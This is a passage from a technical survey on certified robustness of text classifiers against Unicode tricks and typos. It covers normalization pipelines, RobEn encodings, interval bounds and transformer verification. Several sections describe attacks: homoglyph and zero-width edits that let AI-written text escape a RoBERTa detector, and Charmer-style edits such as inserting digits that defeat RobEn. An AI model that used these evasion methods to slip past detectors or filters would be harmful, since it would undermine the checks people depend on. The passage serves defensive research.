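Some invisible characters carry meaning. One Persian word in the standard means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. In Sinhala, removing the zero-width joiner from "Sri Lanka" makes the first part of the name look unacceptable. Joiners also hold many emoji together. One of Di Cristofaro's examples is the face with spiral eyes, which is made of a face with crossed-out eyes, a joiner and a dizzy symbol. Without the joiner, it becomes two separate emoji.

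A pipeline can follow the Unicode Consortium's rules for keeping joiners only where they normally affect appearance. An attacker can then add or remove joiners in those places, and the guarantee no longer covers those edits. The rules are also imperfect, since most of the sequences they permit in Tamil look the same with or without the joiner.

Mapping Cyrillic letters to Latin ones damages Russian text. The word "сор", meaning litter, turns into the English "cop". A pipeline could apply the table only to words that mix scripts, but an attacker can spell some English words entirely in Cyrillic letters. The standard's example is "ѕсоре", which looks like "scope". Rejecting mixed scripts would also exclude legitimate names such as "Toys-Я-Us".

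Mady and colleagues' pipeline removes all accents and invisible format characters. They tested it only on English and left open whether it would work for other scripts.

### Tests on detectors of AI-written text

Both 2026 papers test normalization on detectors of AI-written text. Creanga and Dinu attacked a detector based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by replacing letters with homoglyphs. Replacing 5% of characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of AI-written texts escape detection. Replacing 20%, about 60 per text, reduced the detection rate from 100% to 59%. Replacing more did not change the rate further.

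NFKC had no effect, and 41% of the altered texts still escaped detection. The lookup table reduced this to 2%. A table that covered every homoglyph in the attack and changed nothing else would have reduced it to 0%, because it would have restored the original texts. These figures come from one English-language detector that was already poor. At its default threshold, it flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as AI-written.

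Mady and colleagues asked whether to normalize the training data, the texts to be classified, or both. They trained detectors of AI-written text on about 1.5 million texts and tested them on RAID, a benchmark that includes twelve kinds of attack. The table shows the share of AI-written texts detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts.

| Training data | Texts to be classified | All test texts | Unattacked texts only |
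|---|---|---|---|
| normalized | raw | 79.48% | 95.28% |
| raw | raw | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| normalized | normalized | 94.52% | 95.44% |
| raw | normalized | 96.57% | 96.98% |

Training on raw text and normalizing only at inference gave the best result. Mady and colleagues explain that normalization turns many attacked training texts into exact copies of the originals. Normalizing a sample of 1,892 RAID texts left only 1,223 distinct ones, so a detector trained on normalized data sees fewer examples and no homoglyph or zero-width attacks.

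But the two-point advantage over normalizing both is weak evidence, because most of it also appears on unattacked texts and three training runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 10.68 points.

The evidence for normalizing at inference is much stronger. Without it, the detector trained on normalized data caught only 11.05% of texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces, while the detector trained on raw data caught 85.78% and 73.80%. Normalizing the texts first raised both figures for the raw-trained detector to 96.98%, exactly its score on unattacked text. This match follows from the proof, since an attacked text that normalizes to the same string as the original must get the same score.

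On two other collections without Unicode attacks, normalizing at inference left the detectors' scores unchanged to four decimal places. This defence seems to have almost no effect on performance when there is no attack, at least for ordinary English.

### Which edits the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers only edits that a particular pipeline provably undoes:

| Edit, any number of times | Covered if the pipeline | Not covered |
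|---|---|---|
| Storing an accented letter differently | ends in a single normalization form | adding or removing a visible accent, unless the pipeline strips accents |
| Using fullwidth or other compatibility variants | applies NFKC | look-alikes from other scripts |
| Adding invisible characters | removes them before it joins accents to letters | joiners that it keeps for Persian or emoji |
| Swapping homoglyphs | maps both characters to the same one | look-alikes missing from its table |
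| Reordering with direction controls | restores the display order | a visible change of order |
| Adding hidden deletions | carries out the deletions | visible extra letters |

The pipeline does not cover ordinary typos. It leaves "flim" unchanged, so the classifier receives a different input from "film" and may give a different answer. The full skeleton covers a few misspellings, such as "fi1m" with a digit 1, but only because they look like the correct word. Covering ordinary typos requires a function c, such as the robust encodings of Jones and colleagues, that maps more texts to the same output.

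However, normalization can extend a certificate that does cover typos. Suppose c maps each character to at most one character, regardless of its neighbours. Then a typo in the original text changes the normalized text by at most one edit, and homoglyphs and invisible characters that c undoes don't change it at all. So if f has a certificate for k character edits at c(x), the system is safe against k typos combined with any number of such homoglyphs and invisible characters. The full skeleton doesn't meet this condition because it turns "m" into two letters, so one typo can count as two edits.

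## Robust encodings that give a word and its typos one representation

Different words can share a typo, whereas a normalization table for look-alikes can put every character into exactly one group. Deleting the n from "aunt" gives "aut", and so does inserting a u into "at". If every word had the same representation as all of its typos, "at" and "aunt" would both have the same representation as "aut", and therefore as each other. RobEn (short for "robust encodings"), a method by Jones and colleagues, handles this by merging some of the words that share typos and keeping others apart. Where a typo can still change the representation, RobEn runs the classifier on every representation that could result.

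RobEn works word by word. A function π turns each string into an encoded word, so a text with words x₁ to x_L becomes

α(x) = [π(x₁), …, π(x_L)]

and the classifier g receives only α(x). The attacker may make one typo in every word but may not change a word's first or last character. The design problem is to choose which words share an encoding.

### Words that share a typo

Jones and colleagues start from the 100,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of American English, leaving out any that are missing from a standard collection of word vectors. They treat these words as the points of a graph and draw an edge between two words if some string is a possible typo of both. Their illustration uses five words, and the typo rules give it these edges:

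| Words | A typo they share |
|---|---|
| at, aunt | aut |
| at, abet | aet |
| aunt, abet | auet |
| abet, about | abot |
| about, abrupt | abrut |

The other five pairs have no typo in common.

The simpler of RobEn's two encodings, connected components, gives two words the same encoding whenever a chain of edges links them. All five words above therefore share an encoding, even though "at" and "about" share no typo. Every typo of a vocabulary word also has the same encoding as the word itself, so the invariance argument for normalization applies. However, the classifier cannot tell "at" from "about". Because typos never change a word's first or last letter, all words in a cluster share those letters, so "at" can't merge with "it".

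The encoding also needs a rule for strings outside the vocabulary, which include nearly all typos. RobEn gives such a string the encoding of the most frequent word it could be a typo of. For example, "aut" gets the encoding of "at", even in "my aut Mary", where the writer meant "aunt". Strings that could not be typos of any vocabulary word all share one code.

### Stability and fidelity

The second encoding merges fewer words, but a few typos will change the encoding. Jones and colleagues choose the clusters by balancing two scores.

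Stability measures how few encodings an attacker can reach. Let B_π(w) be the set of encodings that word w and its typos can have, and let ρ(w) be the word's share of ordinary text. Then

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · |B_π(w)|

The best possible value is −1, when no typo of any word changes its encoding.

Fidelity measures how much information the merging preserves. Each word w gets a vector v_w with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Each cluster gets the average μ of its members' vectors, weighted by frequency. Then

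Fid = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v_w − μ_c(w)‖²

where c(w) is the cluster that contains w. For a cluster of two words with frequencies p and q, the loss works out to 2pq/(p + q). If one word is much rarer than the other, this is about twice the rarer word's frequency, so merging a rare word into a common one costs little, while merging two common words costs a lot. The reasoning is that a classifier trained on a shared encoding will mostly learn to treat it as the more common word.

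The combined score is

Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab

with γ between 0 and 1. The paper speaks of minimizing Φ in places, but with these signs the best clustering is the one with the highest value. The algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster. At each step, it looks at pairs of clusters joined by an edge and merges the pair that raises Φ most. It stops when no merge raises Φ. This procedure, called agglomerative clustering, does not always find the best possible clusters.

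Suppose "at" makes up 60% of a text, "about" 30%, "aunt" 6%, "abrupt" 3% and "abet" 1%. These frequencies are invented. With γ = 0.3, the value that Jones and colleagues use, the algorithm makes three merges:

| Clusters | Stab | Fid | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| every word alone | −1.12 | 0 | −0.784 |
| "at" and "aunt" merge | −1.05 | −0.109 | −0.768 |
| "about" and "abrupt" merge | −1.02 | −0.164 | −0.763 |
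| "abet" joins "about" and "abrupt" | −1.01 | −0.181 | −0.761 |
| all five together | −1.00 | −0.545 | −0.864 |

In the first row, "at" and "about" have one encoding each, because any typo they share with a rarer word gets their encoding. "Aunt" has two, since its typo "aut" counts as "at", and "abrupt" has two because it also shares a typo with a more common word. "Abet" has four, its own and those of "at", "aunt" and "about". The frequency-weighted total is 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 1.12.

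The algorithm stops before the last row because merging "at" with "about" would reduce fidelity far more than it would increase stability. Only "abet" still has typos that change its encoding. The result depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0 all five words merge, and at γ = 0.4 none do. Jones and colleagues picked 0.3 because it gave the highest robust accuracy on a part of SST-2 set aside for tuning.

### Checking a whole sentence

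To certify a sentence, RobEn encodes every typo of every word, which takes at most a few hundred lookups per word. This gives a short list of possible encodings for each word. RobEn then runs the classifier on every combination of these encodings. If three words in a sentence have two possible encodings each, as "abet" does, and the rest have one, the classifier runs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times, even if the sentence has millions of misspelled versions.

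If the classifier gives the correct label for every combination, the sentence has a deterministic certificate. If it fails on even one, some set of typos produces that combination, so the sentence is vulnerable. The method is complete, and the share of sentences that pass is the exact robust accuracy, except that Jones and colleagues count the tiny share of texts with more than 10,000 encodings as errors.

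With the agglomerative clusters, 66% of SST-2 sentences have only one possible encoding, compared with 25% of the longer texts in RTE. Most texts in both datasets have fewer than nine possible encodings.

Even with connected components, the share is only 86.9% on SST-2 and 40.4% on RTE, because texts contain words outside the vocabulary. For example, the old word "anent" is not one typo away from any word in the five-word vocabulary above, so it gets the encoding for unknown strings. Deleting its e gives "annt", which could be a typo of "aunt", so it gets a different encoding.

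As with normalization, the guarantee holds whatever tokenizer and classifier follow the encoding. Jones and colleagues encode the training texts and then train BERT on them in the usual way. To make use of BERT's pretraining on English, they represent each cluster by its most frequent word, and unknown strings by BERT's marker for a hidden word. With the five-word clusters, BERT receives "my aunt was abrupt" as "my at was about". Their released code builds the clusters once, from word frequencies, and reuses them for every task.

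### Correcting the typos instead

An alternative to robust encodings is to correct typos before the text reaches the classifier. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) does this with a neural spelling corrector. The corrector builds on a network from *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (2016), which represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. It uses the whole sentence to predict the intended word at each position from a list of 10,000.

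The attacks in this work alter only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and they skip very common words. One such edit lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two lowered it to 24.6%. Retraining BERT on successful attacks raised its accuracy under one edit only to 47.0%.

The corrector helped much more, but the gain depended on how it handled words it could not recognize. Pruthi and colleagues tried three options: leaving the word as typed, passing it to a second corrector with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and replacing it with "a". They also measured sensitivity, which is the number of different outputs that typos of one word can produce, divided by the number of typos tried.

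| Unrecognized words | Words wrong after correction | Sensitivity | BERT's accuracy after one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left as typed | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| second corrector | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| replaced with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Replacing words with "a" gave the least accurate corrections but the best protection, because it left the attacker the fewest different inputs to choose from. RobEn's stability measure is closely related to this number of inputs.

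A corrector that uses context is difficult to certify because a typo in one word can change how it corrects the neighbouring words. A program therefore can't list the possible outputs one word at a time, and would have to try every combination of typos in the sentence.

### Results on six tasks

Jones and colleagues tested RobEn on six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. The table compares ordinary BERT with BERT trained on the agglomerative clusters. The attack on ordinary BERT could place one typo in every word.

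| Task | BERT, clean text | BERT, after attack | RobEn, clean text | RobEn, exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is the review positive? | 93.8% | 8.7% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| MRPC: do two news sentences mean the same? | 87.7% | 10.0% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 91.3% | 17.4% | 85.0% | 81.4% |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 84.6% | 0.7% | 69.1% | 62.8% |
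| QNLI: does the sentence answer the question? | 88.6% | 0.7% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 71.1% | 1.8% | 59.2% | 49.8% |
| Average | 86.2% | 6.6% | 76.1% | 71.3% |

BERT with the typo corrector averaged 78.2% on clean text and 35.3% after the same attack, which tried only a handful of typos per word. Adding random typos to BERT's training data gave 83.1% on clean text and 12.2% after the attack. RobEn with connected components had 72.7% accuracy on clean text and 70.0% robust accuracy, so keeping more words apart than connected components do improved both figures.

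On average, RobEn's clean accuracy is 10.1 points lower than ordinary BERT's, and typos lower its accuracy by another 4.8 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from the encoding itself and affects every user, even without an attack. Clean accuracy falls most on MNLI, from 84.6% to 69.1%, probably because the answer often depends on a single word. The guarantee is worth very little on RTE, because the task has two possible answers and a program that always gave the same one would be perfectly robust and right about half the time.

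The results on sentiment are much better. RobEn's 80.7% accuracy on SST-2 holds with a typo in every word, whereas the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues reached 75.0% against a single typo. On each of the six tasks, changing just four words was enough to lower RobEn's accuracy as much as changing every word could.

### Scrambled letters

One kind of misspelling does fall into separate groups. If the attacker may put a word's inner letters in any order, but may not add, remove or change any, then all versions of the word have the same first letter, the same last letter and the same letters in between. Sorting the inner letters gives each group a unique name:

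R(w) = first letter + sorted inner letters + last letter

*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how language models handle scrambled words, gives the example of "embedding", which becomes "ebddeimng" when its inner letters are sorted alphabetically. Any scramble of the word that keeps the first and last letters in place gets the same encoding. No string belongs to two groups of scrambles, so there is no need to trade stability for fidelity. The rule also works for words outside the vocabulary, since any string can be sorted.

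When Jones and colleagues built RobEn's clusters to handle scrambled words, its clean and robust accuracy were identical, averaging 81.4%. A limited attack with scrambled words reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. The protection lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points on SST-2 and 8.4 points on MNLI.

The remaining ambiguity comes from real words that are scrambles of each other. "Form" and "from" have the same encoding, as do "trial" and "trail", and "united" and "untied". The classifier can tell them apart only by using the rest of the sentence.

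### Breaking the rules

The usefulness of RobEn's guarantee depends on how realistic its typo rules are. In their 2024 paper on the Charmer attack, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this on SST-2, with up to ten edits per sentence. They started with five restrictions common in earlier work, then dropped them one at a time. The figures are the share of correctly classified sentences whose label the attack changed.

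| Restriction dropped | BERT with RobEn | BERT with typo corrector |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.96% | 70.34% |
| leave words under four letters alone | 0.96% | 74.61% |
| edit each word only once | 5.46% | 74.09% |
| keep the last letter | 71.72% | 93.91% |
| keep the first letter | 88.93% | 98.58% |
| use only lowercase English letters | 98.09% | 99.22% |
| all five | 100% | 100% |

The top row is consistent with the proof and shows how much stronger RobEn is than the corrector when the attacker uses only edits in the perturbation set. The edits in the lower rows are outside that set, but a spammer can still change a first letter or type a digit.

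RobEn's rule for unknown strings helps explain why these attacks work so well. "Delight7ful" is not a permitted typo of any word, so BERT receives the marker for a hidden word in its place. An attacker can therefore remove the most important words from the classifier's input with one keystroke per word, while leaving them readable to people. Changing the first letter can have the same effect or turn one vocabulary word into another. Inserting a space causes a similar problem, because RobEn encodes the two strings in "deligh tful" separately.

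The 5.46% for repeated edits is weak evidence of robustness, because Charmer can miss pairs of edits that only work together. Most single typos leave RobEn's encoding unchanged, so they give Charmer nothing to guide its choice of a first edit. A search that tries two typos at once might do considerably better.

Jones and colleagues justify keeping the outer letters fixed by citing reading research that found people can understand words with jumbled inner letters. The evidence is stronger for the first letter than for the last. In the research that *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* summarizes, jumbling the beginnings of words made reading harder than jumbling the middles or the ends, which had similar effects. Abad Rocamora and colleagues object more generally that an attacker can make one word unreadable as long as the sentence as a whole still makes sense.

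Adding the missing edits to RobEn's typo rules would extend the guarantee, but it would also make some of the most common English words typos of one another. If the last letter could change, "as", "at" and "an" would all be linked, and so would "not" and "now". If the first letter could change too, "at" would also link to "it", and "it" to "is" and "in". Merging common words reduces fidelity more than merging rare ones. Keeping them apart would give many words several possible encodings, and the number of combinations in a sentence would grow quickly.

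Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that defences based on recognizing words give a false sense of security and that adversarial training is more promising. Training BERT against Charmer cut the success rate of one-edit attacks from 64.02% to 20.34%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.43% to 87.20%. That is still higher than the 83.94% of their RobEn model, with far fewer restrictions on the edits. However, the trained model has no certificate, and it was tested only on single edits from the attack it was trained against. The HotFlip results showed that testing against the training attack can be misleading.

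### Context, retraining and later encodings

RobEn also ignores context. A person reading "my aut Mary" knows that the word is "aunt", but RobEn always chooses the more frequent "at". Jones and colleagues agree that a perfect corrector would be better, since it would preserve every word without giving the attacker any options. But they argue that existing correctors make mistakes, and that checking the consequences of those mistakes would require searching through all combinations of typos. They see no basic conflict between context and robust encodings, and leave designing a stable encoding that uses context as an open problem.

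Another limitation is that RobEn relies on a fixed list of English words, which often lacks names, new words and words from other languages. RobEn replaces a missing word with the code for unknown strings or, if the word happens to resemble a listed one, with the listed word's encoding.

Later work has mostly tried to add typo resistance with less compute. *MockingBERT* (2022) notes that RobEn loses accuracy on clean text and proposes a way to make an existing model more resistant without retraining it. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) also criticizes RobEn, because it requires retraining, which takes more compute as models grow. It instead proposes a component that can be placed in front of an already trained model and uses some of the surrounding context.

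Other encodings give a word and its typos similar representations instead of identical ones. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes several, including short codes computed from a word's letter sequences and representations based on images of the characters. RobEn's kind of proof requires identical representations. If each typo produces even a slightly different input, the classifier may treat it differently, and there are again far too many inputs to check.

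*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from Google, is probably the best-known encoding of this type. It converts up to 16 characters of each word into binary codes and passes them through a small network, trained on words from 157 languages to place a word and its misspellings close together. RETVec has no fixed vocabulary and accepts any Unicode character, which avoids two of RobEn's weaknesses. On AG-News, three character-level attacks succeeded against a small BERT model 44.8% of the time on average with RETVec, compared with 71.3% with SentencePiece, a common subword tokenizer. Clean accuracy was 93.7% with RETVec and 89.8% with SentencePiece. However, RETVec's accuracy under attack was only 51.7%, and it offers no certificate.

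Google now uses RETVec in Gmail's spam filter. Google's *improving text classification* (2023) reports that RETVec improved the spam detection rate by 38% and reduced false positives by 19.4%. In an earlier internal test, Bursztein and colleagues found that RETVec caught 38% of the spam the old model had missed, which raised the share of all spam caught by only about half a percentage point. The old model must already have been catching nearly 99% of spam, so the 38% in Google's announcement presumably also refers to spam the old model had missed.

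## Interval bounds for character substitutions

Unlike RobEn's proof, interval bound propagation doesn't require a word and its typos to have exactly the same representation. It calculates a range for every number inside a network, wide enough to include the value that any misspelled version of the text could produce, and carries these ranges forward to the final scores. If the bottom of the correct label's range is above the top of every other label's range, the text has a deterministic certificate. Huang and colleagues used this method in a 2019 paper to certify text classifiers against character substitutions.

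### Ranges through one layer

A typical layer computes weighted sums, h = Wx + b, and then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose each input x_i lies between l_i and u_i. A weighted sum is lowest when the inputs with positive weights are at the bottom of their ranges and those with negative weights are at the top. If W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, the rule is

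lowest h = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

highest h = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

ReLU never falls as its input rises, so its output ranges from max(0, lowest h) to max(0, highest h).

For example, a network with two inputs might compute h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2. Its score is ReLU(h₂) − ReLU(h₁) + 0.5, and a score above zero means "positive review". The score at (1, 2) is 1.5. The table shows the ranges when each input may move from that point by up to 0.5 and by up to 1.

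| Quantity | Inputs move by up to 0.5 | Inputs move by up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2 |
| x₂ | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 |
| h₁ | −2 to 0 | −3 to 1 |
| h₂ | 0 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| ReLU(h₁) | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(h₂) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Score | 0.5 to 2.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 |

The bounds in the middle column prove that the label cannot change. In the last column the proof fails, even though the true lowest score is still 0.5. The bound of −0.5 combines the highest h₁ with an h₂ of zero or less, but h₁ reaches 1 only at the input (2, 1), where h₂ is also 1. The interval bound is too low because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, when both depend on the same inputs.

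### Why a plain box holds every text

A character-level network first replaces each character with its embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Huang and colleagues use 150 numbers per character. The obvious first step is to find the range of each number over all the altered texts, which gives a box in the embedding space.

Suppose the attacker may replace one letter of "cat". Any of the three letters could become any other letter, so the range at each position has to include all 26 embeddings. But the box treats the positions separately, so it also contains "dog" and every other three-letter string. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out, the box for a text of any length contains every text of that length, so a certificate would require the classifier to give them all the same label.

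Boxes work better when the attacker may change every position but has few choices at each. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* uses one box per word, which contains the vectors for that word and up to eight similar words. The attacker may replace all the words at once, so every combination of these replacements is permitted. The boxes overestimate what the attacker can do only because they also include the space between the word vectors.

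### The stretched hull

When an attacker can make up to δ substitutions, Huang and colleagues replace the box with a tighter shape. They take the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the original text and every text one substitution away from it, then stretch the hull away from the original by a factor of δ.

The stretched hull contains every text with up to δ substitutions. To prove this, let x be the original text, written as one long vector with its character embeddings end to end. A substitution at position i adds a vector v_i that is zero everywhere except in the block of numbers for that position. Substitutions at different positions affect different blocks, so their effects add. For j substitutions, with j no larger than δ,

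x + v₁ + … + v_j = (1 − j/δ)·x + (1/δ)·(x + δv₁) + … + (1/δ)·(x + δv_j)

The points x and x + δv_i are corners of the stretched hull. The weights on the right are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the altered text is a weighted average of these corners and lies in the hull.

The hull has too many dimensions to describe in full, but the network's first layer makes that unnecessary. A weighted sum takes its lowest and highest values over a hull at the corners. At each corner, the change in the sum is δ times the change from a single substitution. So if a unit of the first layer has the value a on the original text, and single substitutions lower it by at most s and raise it by at most t, its range is

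a − δs to a + δt

For example, if a unit has the value 0.4, and one substitution can lower it by up to 0.3 or raise it by up to 0.2, its range for three substitutions is −0.5 to 1.0. A program only has to run the first layer once for each single substitution. It can then find the range for any number of substitutions by multiplying the largest decrease and increase by that number and adding each result to the original value.

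The effect of a single substitution has to be stretched to cover several substitutions before ReLU is applied. If a unit is at −1 before ReLU and each of two substitutions adds 1, either one alone leaves the output at zero, but together they raise it to 1. Stretching after ReLU would multiply an effect of zero, so the upper bound would be too low.

The stretched hull is still an over-approximation, because its corners correspond to making the same substitution δ times, which is impossible in a real text. If the most damaging substitutions at three different positions lower the unit by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, its true lowest value is −0.05, while the hull gives −0.5. A program could compute the exact lowest value of each unit from the same runs by adding up the largest drops at different positions. The ranges would still be loose when combined, because two units may reach their lowest values under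 different edits. From the second layer on, the method uses an ordinary box and the rules for ranges given above.

### Training with the bounds

Interval bounds are usually too loose to certify a network that has been trained in the ordinary way. Huang and colleagues therefore use the bounds during training. For each training text, they calculate a worst case in which the correct label has its lowest possible score and every other label has its highest. They then minimize

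κ · ℓ(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct label has a much higher score than the others. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0.25, so the network first learns the task and then learns to keep its worst case under control.

Each network was small, with one convolutional layer that applied the same 100 filters to every stretch of five characters on SST-2 or ten on AG-News. The network then averaged the results over the whole text. Only the AG-News network had more layers before its final scores, two of 100 units each. Training allowed up to three substitutions.

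The table gives exact robust accuracy from exhaustive checks, with up to three substitutions on SST-2 and two on AG-News.

| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, robust | AG-News, clean | AG-News, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 72.0% |
| Against HotFlip | 79.0% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 81.6% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |

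Interval training gave by far the best robust accuracy on SST-2. On AG-News, its robust accuracy was only 5.5 points higher than that of training against HotFlip, and its clean accuracy was 2.9 points lower. Accuracy under HotFlip attack was also closer to exact robust accuracy on AG-News than on SST-2. The AG-News network trained against HotFlip kept 85.5% accuracy under attack, about four points above its exact robust accuracy.

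Huang and colleagues found that, for the network trained with the bounds, the share of AG-News texts the bounds could certify was very close to the exact share that were robust. For networks trained in other ways, the bounds failed to certify most texts, even though many of them were robust.

Training probably helps in part by moving the embeddings of interchangeable characters closer together, which makes the hull smaller. An experiment with whole words supports this explanation. When Huang and colleagues switched to word vectors designed to place synonyms close together, the bounds certified up to 33.2% more examples, even without interval training.

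### What the check costs

The attacker in these experiments could replace each character only with one particular neighbouring key, whereas a real typist can hit any of several. This limit keeps the number of versions with one substitution in the hundreds at most.

Three substitutions give up to 1,436,026 versions of an SST-2 text, and two give up to 260,282 versions of an AG-News text. Huang and colleagues could not check every version for four substitutions on SST-2 or three on AG-News. They say an interval check takes two passes through the network however many substitutions are allowed, one for the lower ends of the ranges and one for the upper ends.

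That count leaves out the first layer, which has to process each single-character substitution. This takes little compute when there are a few hundred substitutions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allow a wider choice of edits, which gives up to tens of thousands of versions per text. They considered interval training impractical because it would have to repeat the first-layer computation for every text throughout training.

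### Why insertions and deletions break the proof

The proof depends on each edit affecting only its own block of numbers. Deleting a character moves every later character one place to the left, so a single deletion can change almost the whole vector. The vector also gets shorter, and the hull can only contain vectors of one length.

Padding the text with blanks solves the length problem, but the stretched hull can still miss a text that is only two deletions away, so a certificate based on it could be wrong. For example, the single deletions of "form" are "orm", "frm", "fom" and "for", which all begin with o or f. In the stretched hull, the embedding at the first position therefore lies on the line through the embeddings of f and o. Deleting both f and o gives "rm", and the embedding of r is generally not on that line.

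For one edit, no stretching is needed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues run every altered text through the network up to the pooling layer, which turns a text of any length into a vector of fixed size. They then draw the box around those vectors. This is sound for insertions and deletions, but in their tests it took slightly longer than running every altered text through the whole network. Swaps are easier to handle because they keep the length and change only two positions.

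### Depth and attention

Interval bounds get looser with every layer, even when the network's output equals its input. Suppose one layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), and the next recovers the original input by taking half the sum and half the difference of those two numbers. If x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, the computed range is −2 to 2 for each output of both layers. Each pair of layers doubles the width of the ranges, so after ten pairs they are 1,024 times too wide. This example leaves out ReLU for simplicity.

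Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and expected deeper ones to have looser bounds. The standard version of BERT has twelve layers, each with several steps, and its attention mechanism causes further problems.

In attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each position in the text. It multiplies a position's query by every key to get scores. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* gives interval rules for these steps. The range of a product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of its factors' endpoints. A softmax weight is highest when its own score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum.

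These rules leave out the constraint that the weights must sum to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The lower ends sum to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest. The ranges alone would allow the second weight to equal the first.

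### Bounds for transformers

Transformers are networks built from attention layers, including BERT and today's large language models. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verification algorithm for them. The algorithm bounds each number by a linear function of earlier ones instead of a fixed range, which preserves some of the dependence that intervals lose. Its bounds were much tighter than simple interval bounds.

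The product of a query number q and a key number k needs a flat surface that lies above it. Suppose q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U. Since (q − q_L)(k_U − k) is never negative, multiplying out gives

qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U

In the same way, (q_U − q)(k − k_L) gives a second upper bound:

qk ≤ k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L

Shi and colleagues use the first of these. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) take a weighted average of both, which is also a valid bound. They adjust the weights by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or time runs out. On six-layer transformers, their method certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method's. They also verified TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model, but describe the field as still "at a very early stage".

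The radius in these results is the distance that one word's embedding may move in any direction, not a number of edits. Such a certificate covers a misspelling only if the misspelled word's embedding is within that distance of the original's and the text still has the same number of tokens.

The certified distances can be very small. Zhang and colleagues let every number in the input embeddings move by up to 0.002 and certified the output of BERT-tiny, a miniature BERT, on 95% of the texts tested. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, they certified the next-token prediction on 40% of texts, or 90% if only the 20 most likely tokens counted as alternatives. But 0.002 is about 7% of the change needed to swap one token for its nearest neighbour, so these certificates don't cover replacing even one token. The results for whole models also rely on an error term estimated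 from random samples and enlarged by a safety factor, so they are weaker than the deterministic certificates for the small character networks. The researchers found no counterexample in 450 checks.

Some recent work starts from real replacements instead. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) take the convex hull of each token's synonyms, which lets the attacker replace every token at once. They report that verifiers cannot yet handle a full language model and that the bounds often become too loose as they pass through the layers. They therefore examine each layer separately, using a set built from sampled inputs.

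*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, is NP-hard when the tokens can vary within boxes, even with only two tokens. The hardness comes from multiplying a varying query by varying keys, not from softmax. On the heads of GPT-2 small, Ataei's bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than linear bounds.

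Ataei can efficiently compute the exact worst case for one attention head if the attacker must choose from a list of replacement tokens. This is the closest of these results to a certificate against typos, but it covers only one of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and only typos that replace one token with another.

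## Verifying user-defined string edits with A3T and ARC

The interval proof for substitutions requires every altered text to have the same length as the original. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed two methods that also allow insertions and deletions. A3T (2020) trains a network to resist a chosen mix of edits but doesn't certify its robustness. ARC (2021) gives deterministic certificates for networks that read a text one symbol at a time.

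Both methods use abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s for proving facts about computer programs without running them on every input. An abstract interpreter follows the steps of a program using a description of many possible values instead of a single value. Interval bound propagation does this for a neural network, using ranges. An abstract interpreter can also merge ranges. If one branch of a program gives a result from 1 to 2 and another gives a result from 5 to 6, the merged range is 1 to 6. That range includes some values that neither branch produces, such as 4, but it also includes every value that either branch can produce. Anything true of every value in the range is therefore true of every actual result.

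### A language for edits

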